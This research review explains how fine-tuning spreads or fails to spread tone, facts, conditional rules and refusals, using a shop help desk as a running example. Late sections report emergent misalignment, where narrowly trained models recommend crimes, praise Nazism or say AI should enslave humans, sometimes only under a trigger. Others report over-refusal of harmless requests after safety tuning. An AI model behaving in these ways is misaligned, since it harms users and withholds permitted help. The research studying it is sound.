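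One experiment compared fine-tuning with using a system prompt to instruct the original models to reply in a natural, conversational tone, in one to four sentences, with a Flesch score above 60. With this prompt, 23.1% of the Llama model's replies passed. After training on 9,000 examples, 97.4% did. Two of OpenAI's models needed far less data. After 100 examples, GPT-4o mini went from 29.4% with the prompt to 90.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini went from 45.6% to 90.1%.

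For the small Llama model, the result with 100 examples depended heavily on the training settings. The share of replies that passed ranged from 23.2% to 95.1% across 18 combinations, and only three exceeded 90%. All three used the highest learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and stored the model's frozen weights as 8-bit integers. With the same learning rate and 16-bit weights, only about half the replies passed. Marquardt and Brule suggest that rounding the weights added noise that prevented overfitting, but they call this speculative.

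The number of training steps may matter more than the number of examples here. The researchers ran through each dataset five times in batches of 32, so 100 examples gave the model fewer than 20 updates and 1,000 gave it about 160. At a low learning rate, 20 updates may not change the weights enough. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether more passes through the first 100 examples would have taught the model as much as adding the other 900 did.

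The comparison with prompting is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The prompt contained no example replies, which are often the easiest way to convey a tone, and all the models were small. Restack, which sells software for deploying custom models, sponsored the work. The fine-tuned models also had a system prompt asking for a conversational tone in training and testing, so although the tone carried over to new subjects, nobody checked whether it would appear without that prompt.

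To check that training had not made the content worse, Marquardt and Brule measured how similar each reply was in meaning to the reference answer. Similarity rose after training, which rules out replies that are off topic. But the measure is a poor test of accuracy, because an answer about the right swimming pool with the wrong closing date would probably score almost as well as a correct one. Questions about such details were common in the data, and a model with a billion parameters can't be expected to know the answers.

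### When a borrowed style lowers mathematics scores

A chat model's style includes its tone and its habits for working through problems, such as how it breaks them into steps, checks the steps and writes out formulas. Fine-tuning can change these habits even when the training data are about something else. In 2026, researchers used LoRA to fine-tune chat models, including Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and three sizes of Qwen, on other models' replies to ordinary chat requests. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions and on following instructions, but some did much worse on competition mathematics, which needs long chains of reasoning. Removing the few mathematics problems from the training data made no difference.

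The Qwen models also lost accuracy when the replies came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are. This suggests that the loss wasn't simply a result of imitating weaker models. Training on lists of three-digit numbers written by another model did much less damage than training on the chat replies, even though the lists were harder to predict. This is evidence against the explanation that replies from a different model disrupt the weights because they are hard to predict.

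The researchers tentatively concluded that the training had forced the models to reason in a way they were bad at. For example, after training on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the Qwen models stopped using the mathematical notation and headings they normally used. Starting a trained Qwen model's answer with some text from the original Qwen improved its accuracy. A little further training on replies the model had written before the experiment also usually restored its scores. Those replies answered general chat requests, so they could hardly have retaught it the mathematics. The model must still have had the ability, but the new style had made it harder to use.

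A change of tone alone did not have this effect. When the researchers had models write replies in the voice of a pirate and then trained each model on its own replies, there was little or no loss in mathematics, perhaps because a model that talks like a pirate can still break a problem into steps in its usual way. A warm tone may therefore be harmless in a help-desk assistant's training data, but if another model wrote the replies, training on them could also change how the assistant works out a refund.

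The researchers then tested whether a label could confine the damage. They trained the model on an equal mix of its own replies and another model's, with the system prompt marking the first as mode A and the second as mode B. The model solved mathematics problems as well as before under mode A but scored lower under mode B, so the training had not damaged its reasoning in general. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen models again kept the two modes apart, but Llama 3.3 70B did worse in both. Its mode B replies came from Llama 3.1 8B and may have been too similar to its own for the label to make much difference, though this doesn't explain why the label worked with LoRA.

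Including examples of the other model's replies in the prompt during training, then leaving them out when the model was used, also reduced the damage in the largest Qwen model and DeepSeek. It helped less in Llama 3.3 70B and the smallest Qwen.

Each test used only 200 problems, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the researchers describe each piece of evidence as weak on its own. Some of the damage may also go deeper than style. When the researchers gave a trained Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each problem, the gap between it and the original model narrowed but did not close. Still, the experiments suggest that broad imitation of ChatGPT may have failed to raise test scores in 2023 partly because the imitating models had more trouble using their own knowledge, as well as lacking ChatGPT's.

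### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can store a fact during fine-tuning and still fail to use it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on information with putting the same information in the prompt, which is called in-context learning and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

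One of their datasets, from earlier work, consists of 3,600 short descriptions of invented celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description, as in a sentence that introduces Daphne Barrington as the director of a certain film. For others, the data include both orders. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model descriptions of people from the first group and had it choose the matching name from four options. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, although random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

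This failure, known as the reversal curse, occurs because when "Daphne Barrington" always comes first, training makes the film more likely after her name but does not make her name more likely after the film. The names in the second group did sometimes come after a description, so training had made them more likely in that position. The fine-tuned model consistently chose one of those names, which is why it did worse than chance.

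Lampinen and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap for deductions. They trained the model on 69 pairs of statements with invented words, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", then tested whether it would conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance, and in-context learning did much better. A model has to combine both statements to draw the conclusion. With in-context learning, both are in the prompt, but after fine-tuning the model would have to recover them from its weights.

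Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals when the dataset was larger, with 2,200 short articles about a system of invented animals and objects. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the other facts in such a dataset help indirectly. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" might connect eagles with birds through the wings. In-context learning still did better overall, but neither method did well on categories that had only one fact in the articles. With a smaller version of Gemini, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on some tests, including deductions.

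The researchers also combined the two methods. They gave the model the training text in its prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and deductions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on the larger dataset often matched or beat in-context learning. The additions contain no new information about the celebrities or the animals, but they train the model to use the same facts in the directions that later questions require.

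Putting each sentence of the expanded data into a separate training example also helped. Once a document has stated a fact, a rephrasing two lines later is easy to predict, so the model learns little from it. When the rephrasing is in a separate example, the model has to predict it without the earlier statement in context.

The main experiments used only Gemini 1.5 models and mostly invented words, which can make in-context learning harder too. The basic failure on reversals is better established, since earlier studies had found it in several other models.

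### Is learning a fact different from learning a tone?

*From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) denies that there is a fundamental difference between learning style and learning knowledge, though its first experiment seems to show one. The researchers rewrote chatbot replies in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and fine-tuned a separate Gemini 1.5 Pro model on 500 to 700 examples of each. Another model then matched ten replies to the ten tones with 96.3% accuracy. When they fine-tuned Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about 2024 weather and sports events, which it could not have known about, it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

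But the two tasks also differ in how much the model has to learn and how closely the test matches the training data. Picking one tone out of ten takes about 3.3 bits of information, and hundreds of examples all repeat the same choice. The test of the articles covered at least several hundred facts, many of them numbers, and an arbitrary three-digit number alone takes about 10 bits. The tone models were also trained and tested on chat replies, while the other model was trained on articles and tested with questions.

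To separate these factors, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab fine-tuned nearly 700 models and tested each in six ways. They varied the number of facts from 20 to 4,000, the kind of fact, the form of the training text, and whether the facts were about real things, invented things or a character the model was to play.

The form of the training text mattered a great deal. Question-and-answer pairs gave the best or nearly the best results on every test except reasoning problems, while encyclopaedia-style articles were among the worst. Training on questions and answers beat training on articles even when the test was to fill a gap in an article. The researchers cannot fully explain this result. They gave each fact about the same amount of text in every format, so the articles did not simply contain less information.

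Numbers were harder to learn than other facts. The models' wrong answers usually had the right order of magnitude, such as 912 donors instead of 578, so the models had learned the rough size of the number but not its exact value. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew, even though the amount of training text grew in proportion.

The models showed no clear difference between learning facts about the outside world and learning facts about their own character. This is the main evidence against a divide between knowledge and style, but it isn't quite conclusive, because many of the character facts were ordinary facts in the first person, such as how many miles of trails a park ranger knows. Learning those is not the same as learning to sound like a park ranger. The "emotional" facts, such as that the ranger speaks with enthusiasm, came closest to tone, and the models learned these at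 least as easily as other non-numerical facts.

These results fit well with those of Lampinen and colleagues. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab kept only the test questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five with the information in its prompt, so every failure in their experiments is a case where in-context learning succeeds and fine-tuning does not. Both groups found that fine-tuning works best when the test resembles the training data, and that models have trouble combining what they have learned in fine-tuning with further reasoning.

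Tone has an advantage on all of these counts because the model uses it in the same form in which it learned it, as a reply to a user, and never has to produce it in reverse or combine it with anything. A researcher could test tone the way Lampinen and colleagues tested facts, by describing a manner of speaking and asking the model which of several trained characters speaks that way. None of these experiments included such a test, and tone might be just as hard to recall in reverse as facts are.

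The help desk has to give customers information in the form they need. Suppose the shop introduces a 30-day limit on returns. Dozens of differently worded questions and answers about the limit would probably teach it to the model better than the policy document would. But the model might still state the limit correctly when asked for it and fail to apply it when a customer asks on 5 April whether they can return a coat bought on 3 March.

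### How closely does the learned style match?

Most of these experiments measured style too crudely to show whether a model reproduces its examples accurately. In the test with ten tones, an exaggerated imitation would be easier to recognise than an accurate one. In the conversational-tone study, any reply with a Flesch score of at least 60 passed, so a model that always wrote in four-word sentences would have done very well.

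Gudibande and colleagues gave imitators and ChatGPT the same prompts and measured how similar their replies were. They also compared two of ChatGPT's own replies to each prompt. Since ChatGPT doesn't answer the same way twice, the similarity between those two replies gives a rough upper limit for the imitators.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT reply |
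|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's reply | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The imitation model had fully picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone at 20 million tokens, but the other features kept improving with more data. Tone applies to every reply, whereas a list suits only some questions. The figures for lists and summaries leave out cases where the imitation model used a list and ChatGPT did not, so a model that put everything in lists would score 100%. A high correlation in length is harder to get with a uniform habit, since the model has to write longer replies to the prompts where ChatGPT did. This correlation also improved more slowly than tone.

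A model can also produce better replies while becoming a worse match for the text it imitates. As Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for longer, it gave lower probability to Stack Exchange answers held out of training, which is usually a sign of overfitting, but ChatGPT rated its replies higher. They therefore ignored the held-out loss and chose the final model based on its replies to 50 prompts. That is sensible for building a good assistant, but a high rating from a judge could be misleading if the goal is a model that writes as a particular person does, with the same variety.

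## Do rules that apply only in some cases carry over?

Fine-tuning can go wrong with a conditional rule in two opposite ways. A model that already follows the rule may lose one half of it if the training examples only use the other half. A model that learns the rule from examples may also apply it to similar requests that don't meet its condition. Both failures depend heavily on how the condition varies within the dataset, and adding unrelated data does little to prevent them.

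### Training on one half of a rule

In 2026, researchers tested what happens to a rule that a model already obeys when the model is fine-tuned on only half of the cases the rule covers. They mostly used a Qwen chat model with 235 billion parameters. In one experiment, the prompt instructed the model to write like a seven-year-old if a number x was below 0.9 and in a formal academic style otherwise. The prompt then gave a value for x and asked an ordinary question, such as how to make a cake.

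Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model followed both halves of this rule. The researchers then collected replies from GPT-4o mini to prompts in which x was always below 0.9, so all of them called for childish prose. They fine-tuned the Qwen model on these replies and tested it on prompts with x above 0.9. The rule's wording had not changed, so a model that still obeyed it would write like an academic.

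The trained model wrote like a child instead. The same happened in almost all experiments of this kind, whether the condition was a threshold, a flag set to 0 or 1, or a year (2025 in training and 2026 in the test). The model treated the rule "if the flag is 0 do X, otherwise do Y" as "always do X". In several experiments, the model already did what the training prompts asked at least 95% of the time before training, so it had little left to learn about X.

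The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary training could remove a harmful behaviour that a model shows only outside training, so a collapse could be good news for them, but it would be a fault in a help desk. Suppose the shop follows OpenAI's advice to repeat its instructions in every training example, the instructions include "If the customer writes in Dutch, reply in Dutch", and all 500 customers wrote in English. The rule then appears in 500 prompts without ever applying, and the trained model may answer Dutch customers in English. The pharmacist rule could fail in the same way if the shop put it in the system prompt but left the five medicine replies out of the data, trusting the instruction to be enough. Both predictions are less secure than the experimental results, because the experimental prompts explicitly gave the value of the condition, while the shop's model has to infer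 it from the customer's message.

Mentioning an unused alternative in the training prompts seems to make a collapse more likely. The researchers compared pairs of experiments that differed in this respect. In one version, the training prompts told the model to refuse to write a haiku if x was below 0.9 and to write it otherwise. In the other, they only told it to refuse, and the test prompts simply asked for a haiku. Across such pairs, the trained behaviour took over much less often when the training prompts did not mention the alternative. The researchers wrote the threshold versions for an earlier project, before they thought of this comparison, so they could not have chosen them to favour the result.

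Direct instructions sometimes failed too. After training on prompts with instructions to answer in English and in capital letters, the model still answered in English when told to use Spanish and capitals. Another model, trained on prompts with instructions to answer mathematics problems correctly, still answered correctly when told to play a student who makes careless errors. Reminding the model in the training prompts that other prompts might request the opposite style made almost no difference.

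### Is the model just getting worse at following instructions?

Heavy fine-tuning can damage a model in general, and a damaged model might ignore a flag along with everything else. The researchers therefore counted a collapse only if the model kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. This was a weak check, since a model can pick the right option without being able to reason at length or follow a complicated request. After a reader raised the problem, they also required the model to keep more than 90% of its performance on olympiad problems and on FollowBench, a test of following several constraints at once.

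The main patterns held under the stricter condition. The largest change was that training a model on its own replies looked more effective at causing a collapse than before, because it did less damage to other abilities. The reminders also looked slightly more effective, but their effect was still weak. The 10% allowance permits some general decline in following instructions, but a decline that small could hardly explain why a model ignores one flag nearly every time.

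The rules mostly collapsed even when the researchers added plenty of ordinary requests that the model had to follow, taking 90% of the training examples from Alpaca or OpenOrca, two public collections of general instructions and replies. Each training step then contained only a tenth as many flag examples, but the collapse usually took less than ten times as many steps, so the model needed fewer flag examples in total to collapse than it did without the general data.

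In the revised results, however, a mixture with general replies written by the original model preserved more of the model's other abilities and prevented more collapses than Alpaca did. Who wrote the extra data may therefore matter more than how much there is. For the shop, another thousand replies about delivery times would probably do nothing to protect the rule about Dutch.

### Several values of the condition

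The rule usually carried over if the training prompts included several values of the condition, with different behaviour required for each. The clearest examples come from prompts in which a tag names the language the model is supposed to use.

| What the prompt specifies | Value in training | Value in the test | Rule after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Spanish | Collapsed |
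| Language | Spanish | English | Survived |
| Language | English, French or German | Spanish | Survived |
| Language | English, British English or Scottish English | Spanish | Collapsed |
| Something to mention | Plants | Animals | Collapsed |
| Something to mention | Elephants | Cats | Survived |

The researchers' informal explanation is that a model learns to ignore a condition when that is easier than using it. If every tag is "English", the model can ignore the tag and still get every training reply right. If the tags vary between English, French and German, it has to use them, and it then tends to follow a "Spanish" tag too. If the tags name three kinds of English, a model that ignores them still gets every reply nearly right.

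This fits the earlier argument that the training loss is the same for a conditional rule and an unconditional one if every example meets the condition. But the loss does not fully determine the outcome with three languages either, because a model that obeyed the tag for English, French and German and answered in English for everything else would also fit the training data perfectly. The Qwen model generalised to Spanish instead, so it seems to have favoured the simpler rule.

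Varying the condition alone isn't enough. In the threshold experiments, x took many values below 0.9, but the required style was the same for all of them, and the rule collapsed. For the same reason, adding referrals about eye drops, antacids and antihistamines would not force the model to learn what distinguishes questions about medicines, whereas adding direct answers about plasters and thermometers would.

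The shop's existing data include both referrals and direct answers, which is an advantage over the flag experiments. The trigger experiment by Wang and colleagues also included examples where the condition applied and examples where it did not, and the model learned the condition almost perfectly.

The researchers cannot fully explain some rows of the table. Swapping English and Spanish reversed the result, perhaps because the Qwen model had seen far more English in pretraining, but they find this explanation unsatisfying. They offer none for the difference between plants and elephants. When they repeated some experiments ten times with the examples in a different order, the number of steps before a collapse varied by up to a factor of about four. A rule that survived one run might therefore have collapsed in a longer one, so the general patterns are better supported than any single row.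 The researchers also expected larger models to keep their rules better, but collapses became less common as the models got smaller.

### Why does the unused half disappear?

The researchers use linear regression as a toy example. Suppose a model predicts b + w·f, where f is the flag, b = 2 and w = 3. It predicts 2 when the flag is 0 and 5 when it is 1. If all the training data have f = 0, the value of w has no effect on the error. A penalty on large weights, which trainers often add to prevent overfitting, then shrinks w towards 0, and the prediction for f = 1 falls from 5 towards 2.

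A penalty cannot work this way in the language models in these experiments, because they were trained with LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, including those that enable the model to read the flag, and a penalty on the added matrices would pull the model back towards its original behaviour. The researchers also argue that a general erosion of unused abilities would not explain why the model stops reading the flag long before it loses its mathematical ability.

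Perhaps ignoring the other half of the rule slightly improves the model's predictions. A model that reads "otherwise, write formally" might occasionally write formally by mistake, and training would correct this. But rules also collapsed when the researchers trained the model on its own replies, which on average leave it nothing to improve. The researchers doubt that any short theory will explain all their results.

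Whether such a rule carries over may depend partly on how similar the prompts are. Two prompts that differ only in a 0 or a 1 probably have a very large K in Ren's formula, so almost any change in the response to one will also appear in the response to the other. The researchers suspect that such prompts make a collapse unusually easy, and they recommend also testing paraphrases. If they are right, the danger to the shop is smaller than the flag experiments suggest, because a Dutch message differs from an English one in nearly every word.

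### Safety examples and over-refusal

A rule can also spread beyond its condition. The best-studied case is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals, to 20,000 general examples from Alpaca and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each mixture. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the model's replies much less harmful, without a measurable loss of general ability. They also tested the model on 50 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. With 2,000 safety examples, the model responded to more than half of these prompts with exaggerated caution.

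Those 2,000 examples made up only 9% of the data. The other 91% showed the model answering people normally, but few of those examples were likely to contain words such as "kill" or "shoot", so they did little to show where refusing should stop.

Although refusal could spread to an innocent question about photography, it could also fail to carry over to a harmful request in an unfamiliar grammatical form. Bianchi and colleagues had converted the harmful questions in their data into instructions, for example turning "How do I break into a house?" into a request for a step-by-step guide. When they trained on the original questions instead, the model complied with harmful instructions more often.

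The pharmacist rule could go wrong in both ways. If all five customers asked questions, the model might still comply with an instruction such as "Make me a dosing schedule for these two tablets". If the shop adds several hundred referrals to fix this, the model may start referring customers to a pharmacist even when they ask about shampoo.

More recent work suggests that the wording of the refusal causes much of the problem. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples and combined them with 1,024 general ones. Most of the safety replies begin with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", and then give reasons. Kim and Kim rewrote the replies in several forms and fine-tuned four pretrained models on each. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

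| Form of the safety replies | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered, in two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 2% and 4% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then reasons | 55% | 2% and 2% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% and 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 4% and 5% |

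Without the stock refusal, the model answered far more harmless questions and complied with only slightly more harmful requests. The fixed opening "Thank you for asking!" caused nearly as much over-refusal as the stock refusal, although it has nothing to do with safety. A fixed opening is easy to predict from a few suspicious words, and once the model has written it, the rest of the cautious reply follows. Kim and Kim also checked which words in the prompt most affected the model's first token. Across 79 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, the most influential words carried the meaning of the request in 78 cases after training on reasons only, but in only 7 after training on refusals with reasons.

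One of their experiments resembles the pharmacist rule quite closely. They chose five risky words, "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and trained a separate model for each. In the training data, the stock refusal appeared only in the about 51 replies to requests containing the chosen word, and the other replies gave only reasons. Each model answered 6 to 24 percentage points fewer of the harmless questions containing its own word than a model trained on reasons alone.

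The largest drop, for "money", is misleading because the other four models also answered 18 points fewer of the money questions. With 50 questions for each word, a drop of 6 points is only three replies. Still, there was a drop for all five words, as expected, which is some evidence that a model can attach a stock sentence to a word instead of to the reason for refusing.

If the help-desk agent opened all five medicine replies with "Please ask your pharmacist", the model might learn to write this whenever it sees "dose" or "tablet", even in a question about dishwasher tablets. Kim and Kim's results suggest that the referral would spread less if it came at the end of each reply, after an explanation of that medicine's risk. A cheerful opening should do no harm, because the agent uses one in all 500 replies, so it doesn't distinguish the medicine questions from the rest. These predictions go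 somewhat beyond the evidence, since safety examples made up a fifth of Kim and Kim's data and medicine replies make up a hundredth of the shop's.

Two other papers help explain why general data did not prevent over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracks how likely a small Qwen model is to refuse three prompts during safety training: one harmful, one that only looks harmful, and one ordinary. Over-refusal appeared early, as one would expect if the model first learns a broad tendency to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares two kinds of harmless training data. Over-refusal remained strong with general examples from Alpaca. Examples built from the harmless parts of the harmful prompts reduced it considerably and still made the model safer. Alpaca didn't protect the flag rules either, and in both cases its requests had little to do with the condition.

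### A format that stays close to its training prompts

Behaviour learned from a narrow task doesn't always spread to other requests. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the pretrained models Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B on a single kind of task, such as writing a poem from its title, and found that the models could then answer general requests. After training on 571 poems, Llama answered a question about the names of the US states by explaining that they mostly come from geographical features or early settlers, rather than by writing verse.

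To measure this, Hewitt and colleagues had a judge model compare each model's replies with those of the same pretrained model fine-tuned on LIMA's general examples. A score of 50% would mean equal quality. The original Llama model won 2.4% of comparisons. It won 22.9% after training on poems and 23.7% after training on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Short programs (16.9%) and recipes (14.6%) helped less. Only chess games did not help (2.1%), and the model trained on them answered almost everything with a chess game.

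The model trained on poetry did not learn to always write a poem, although every prompt in its data asked for one and that rule would have fitted the data as well as "write a poem when someone asks for one". This seems to contradict the flag experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that answering a request requires only a small change to a pretrained model. When Hewitt and colleagues trained a model on LIMA's replies with the requests removed, it still won 43.3% of comparisons. They got 24.4% without any training by adding three handwritten rules to the original model's predictions, which made long replies end sooner, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. A pretrained model already predicts a poem after a request for one, so poetry training may mostly teach it to respond to the request instead of continuing it.

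The similarity of the prompts probably matters here too. Two prompts that differ only in having flag 0 or flag 1 are much more alike than a question about US states and "Write a poem called The Phoenix and the Turtle". Hewitt and colleagues tested the model trained on mathematics problems on requests that varied in similarity to its training data. It used the training format for requests that closely resembled school problems but answered most others in ordinary prose.

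A model could keep most of a format local and still carry its opening or ending into other replies. Every solution in the mathematics data ends with four hash signs and a whole number, and the model trained on it often ended replies on unrelated subjects the same way. The recipe model began its answer about the states with a hyphen, as if starting a list of ingredients.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chess model may have failed because chess games start in so few ways that it learned to begin one with near certainty. Its prompts also contained only the two players' ratings, so unlike the poetry prompts, they gave the model no instruction to connect with the format.

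These results suggest that the help desk's referral may appear only for prompts like the original five, and not when a question about medicine comes in the middle of a long story. A sign-off that ends all 500 replies would behave more like the hash signs and appear everywhere. Hewitt and colleagues studied pretrained models, but a chat model already has a general way of answering, which might keep an unusual format even more local. The researchers advise developers to test a narrowly trained model as thoroughly as a general chatbot, because users may be able to use it as one.

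### Constraints the model has practised

Users often attach constraints to a request, such as a word limit or a required word. A model trained on such examples could learn to obey any constraint, but it may only get better at the ones it practises. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* with IFBench, a set of 58 new kinds of constraint that a program can check, such as including two statements for every question in the reply. Even small models could score over 80% on IFEval, an older test with 25 kinds of constraint, while leading models of mid-2025 scored below 50% on IFBench.

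Pyatkin and colleagues then trained a version of Tülu 3 8B with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when its own replies met their constraints instead of giving it replies to imitate. Training covered IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint and 29 others, none of them from IFBench. The model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Training therefore helped with new constraints too, but the model still failed more than half of them.

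The model did worse when the training prompts limited replies to between 20 and 40 sentences and the test prompts to between 1 and 20 than when the ranges matched. A wider training range that included the test range worked as well as a matching one, and often better. Combining up to five or six constraints in one training prompt also helped, even though the test prompts had at most three.

The training also made the model put the constraints ahead of the task. In one case, the task was to answer a question about how a flower shop should set its prices, and the response had to include several unrelated words and at least six highlighted passages. The model kept repeating the words and never answered the question.

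*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Training Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain, the training set that accompanies IFBench, raised its IFBench score by 16.0 points, while its scores on two tests with broader criteria fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points. These falls are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that the large gain carried over. The median length of the model's replies also dropped from 114 words to 28.5, because the reward checked the constraints and not whether the reply did what the user wanted.

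Goldstein and colleagues also built their own training set, in which many constraints apply to only one section of a document, such as "write the section on history in German". Training on it raised the same model's score on their test by 39.9 points, but its IFBench score by only 0.8 points. But a larger model, Qwen3 32B, could apply much of what it had practised on single sections to whole documents. Training only on constraints for single sections raised its score on constraints for whole documents from 0.604 to 0.805, out of a maximum of 1. Training on both kinds raised it further, to 0.896.

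In research for the evaluation organisation METR, Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned four models on just 240 examples of obeying constraints that applied to their written reasoning rather than their answers. On a second test suite of such constraints, the models' average compliance rose only from 2.9% to 8.8%.

The results from reinforcement learning apply only loosely to the shop's five referrals, which are even fewer in number and are replies for the model to imitate. Those results do suggest that the variety of medicines and situations in the data would affect how widely the model refers customers. If all five customers asked about medicines for adults, the model might refer the next adult with a cough but work out the dose of a puppy's worming tablets itself.

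## Why can a narrow dataset change a model's values or persona?

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of example can change its answers on unrelated subjects, including moral and political ones. The leading explanation is that training makes the model more like a character who would have written the examples. It accounts for many results, including some odd ones from harmless data. But it doesn't predict well which questions the change will affect, or easily explain how a trait can pass from one model to another through lists of numbers.

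### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests that did not mention security. Each reply was only code, with a security vulnerability and no comment on it. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before training, but afterwards it did so more than 80% of the time on held-out requests.

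The researchers then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers recommended crimes, praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and much lower for the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Because the researchers chose the questions, these figures don't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

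In control experiments, training on secure code did not make the model misaligned, so programming data alone are not enough to cause misalignment. Jailbroken models, which were fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, did comply but didn't show the same broad misalignment. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore not just a loss of the model's training to refuse.

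In the most informative control, the replies contained the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for educational purposes, and the broad misalignment disappeared. Since the replies were the same in both datasets, they cannot explain the difference on their own. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent the replies imply. A programmer who slips a vulnerability into a customer's code is probably malicious, unlike one who writes it for a security class.

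Another possible explanation is that the model may have learned to be misaligned only when a request is educational. The eight test questions contained no such request, so this misalignment would not have shown up. Betley and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a model to write insecure code only if the user's message contained a trigger. The model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. Asking the eight questions after an educational request would help to separate the two explanations.

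Even without a deliberate trigger, the effect was partly local. The insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in JSON or as a Python string. The Python format also raised the rate of misaligned answers in models that had seemed unaffected when asked plain questions. A developer who tested such a model only in ordinary conversation could therefore miss the problem.

Betley and colleagues also tested whether stopping training early could produce a model that writes insecure code without the wider misalignment. They tracked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model during training. After about 40 steps, models trained on insecure code began to assign higher probability to misaligned answers than models trained on secure code. The models already differed in how secure their code was by then, but they were still improving at the task, so no stopping point gave the full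 skill without the wider misalignment.

Chat training is not necessary for the effect either. After fine-tuning, the pretrained version of the same Qwen model answered every question with code, so the researchers placed the questions inside a programming task about a web application. The pretrained model then gave misaligned answers at a higher rate than the chat version. The comparison is rough because some answers, such as a line of code that displays "join my cult", could count as either insecure code or a misaligned opinion.

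### Bad advice

Insecure code is an awkward dataset because models fine-tuned on it tend to answer in code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) instead used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to Betley and colleagues, these datasets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, and the effect appeared in Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models were more affected, except in the Gemma family. A single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause the misalignment.

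In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same pattern in eight more areas, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each area, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it misaligned, as measured on 44 test prompts, but training it on the correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, perhaps partly because models trained on the obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the judge classified as incoherent.

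Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment when Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate replies. The reward is a single number per reply, which contains far less information than a written example, so they concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represented it.

Language models wrote most of these datasets, and the evidence from human writing is less clear. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted answers, to a lesser extent.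 A good chemistry answer doesn't suggest a malicious author, so these tests may partly measure a general loss of the chat model's earlier training.

### Why is the general solution easier to learn?

A model that is reckless only about money and a model that is reckless about everything would have the same loss on a dataset of reckless financial advice, so the loss on that dataset can't explain why models tend to learn general recklessness rather than the narrow kind.

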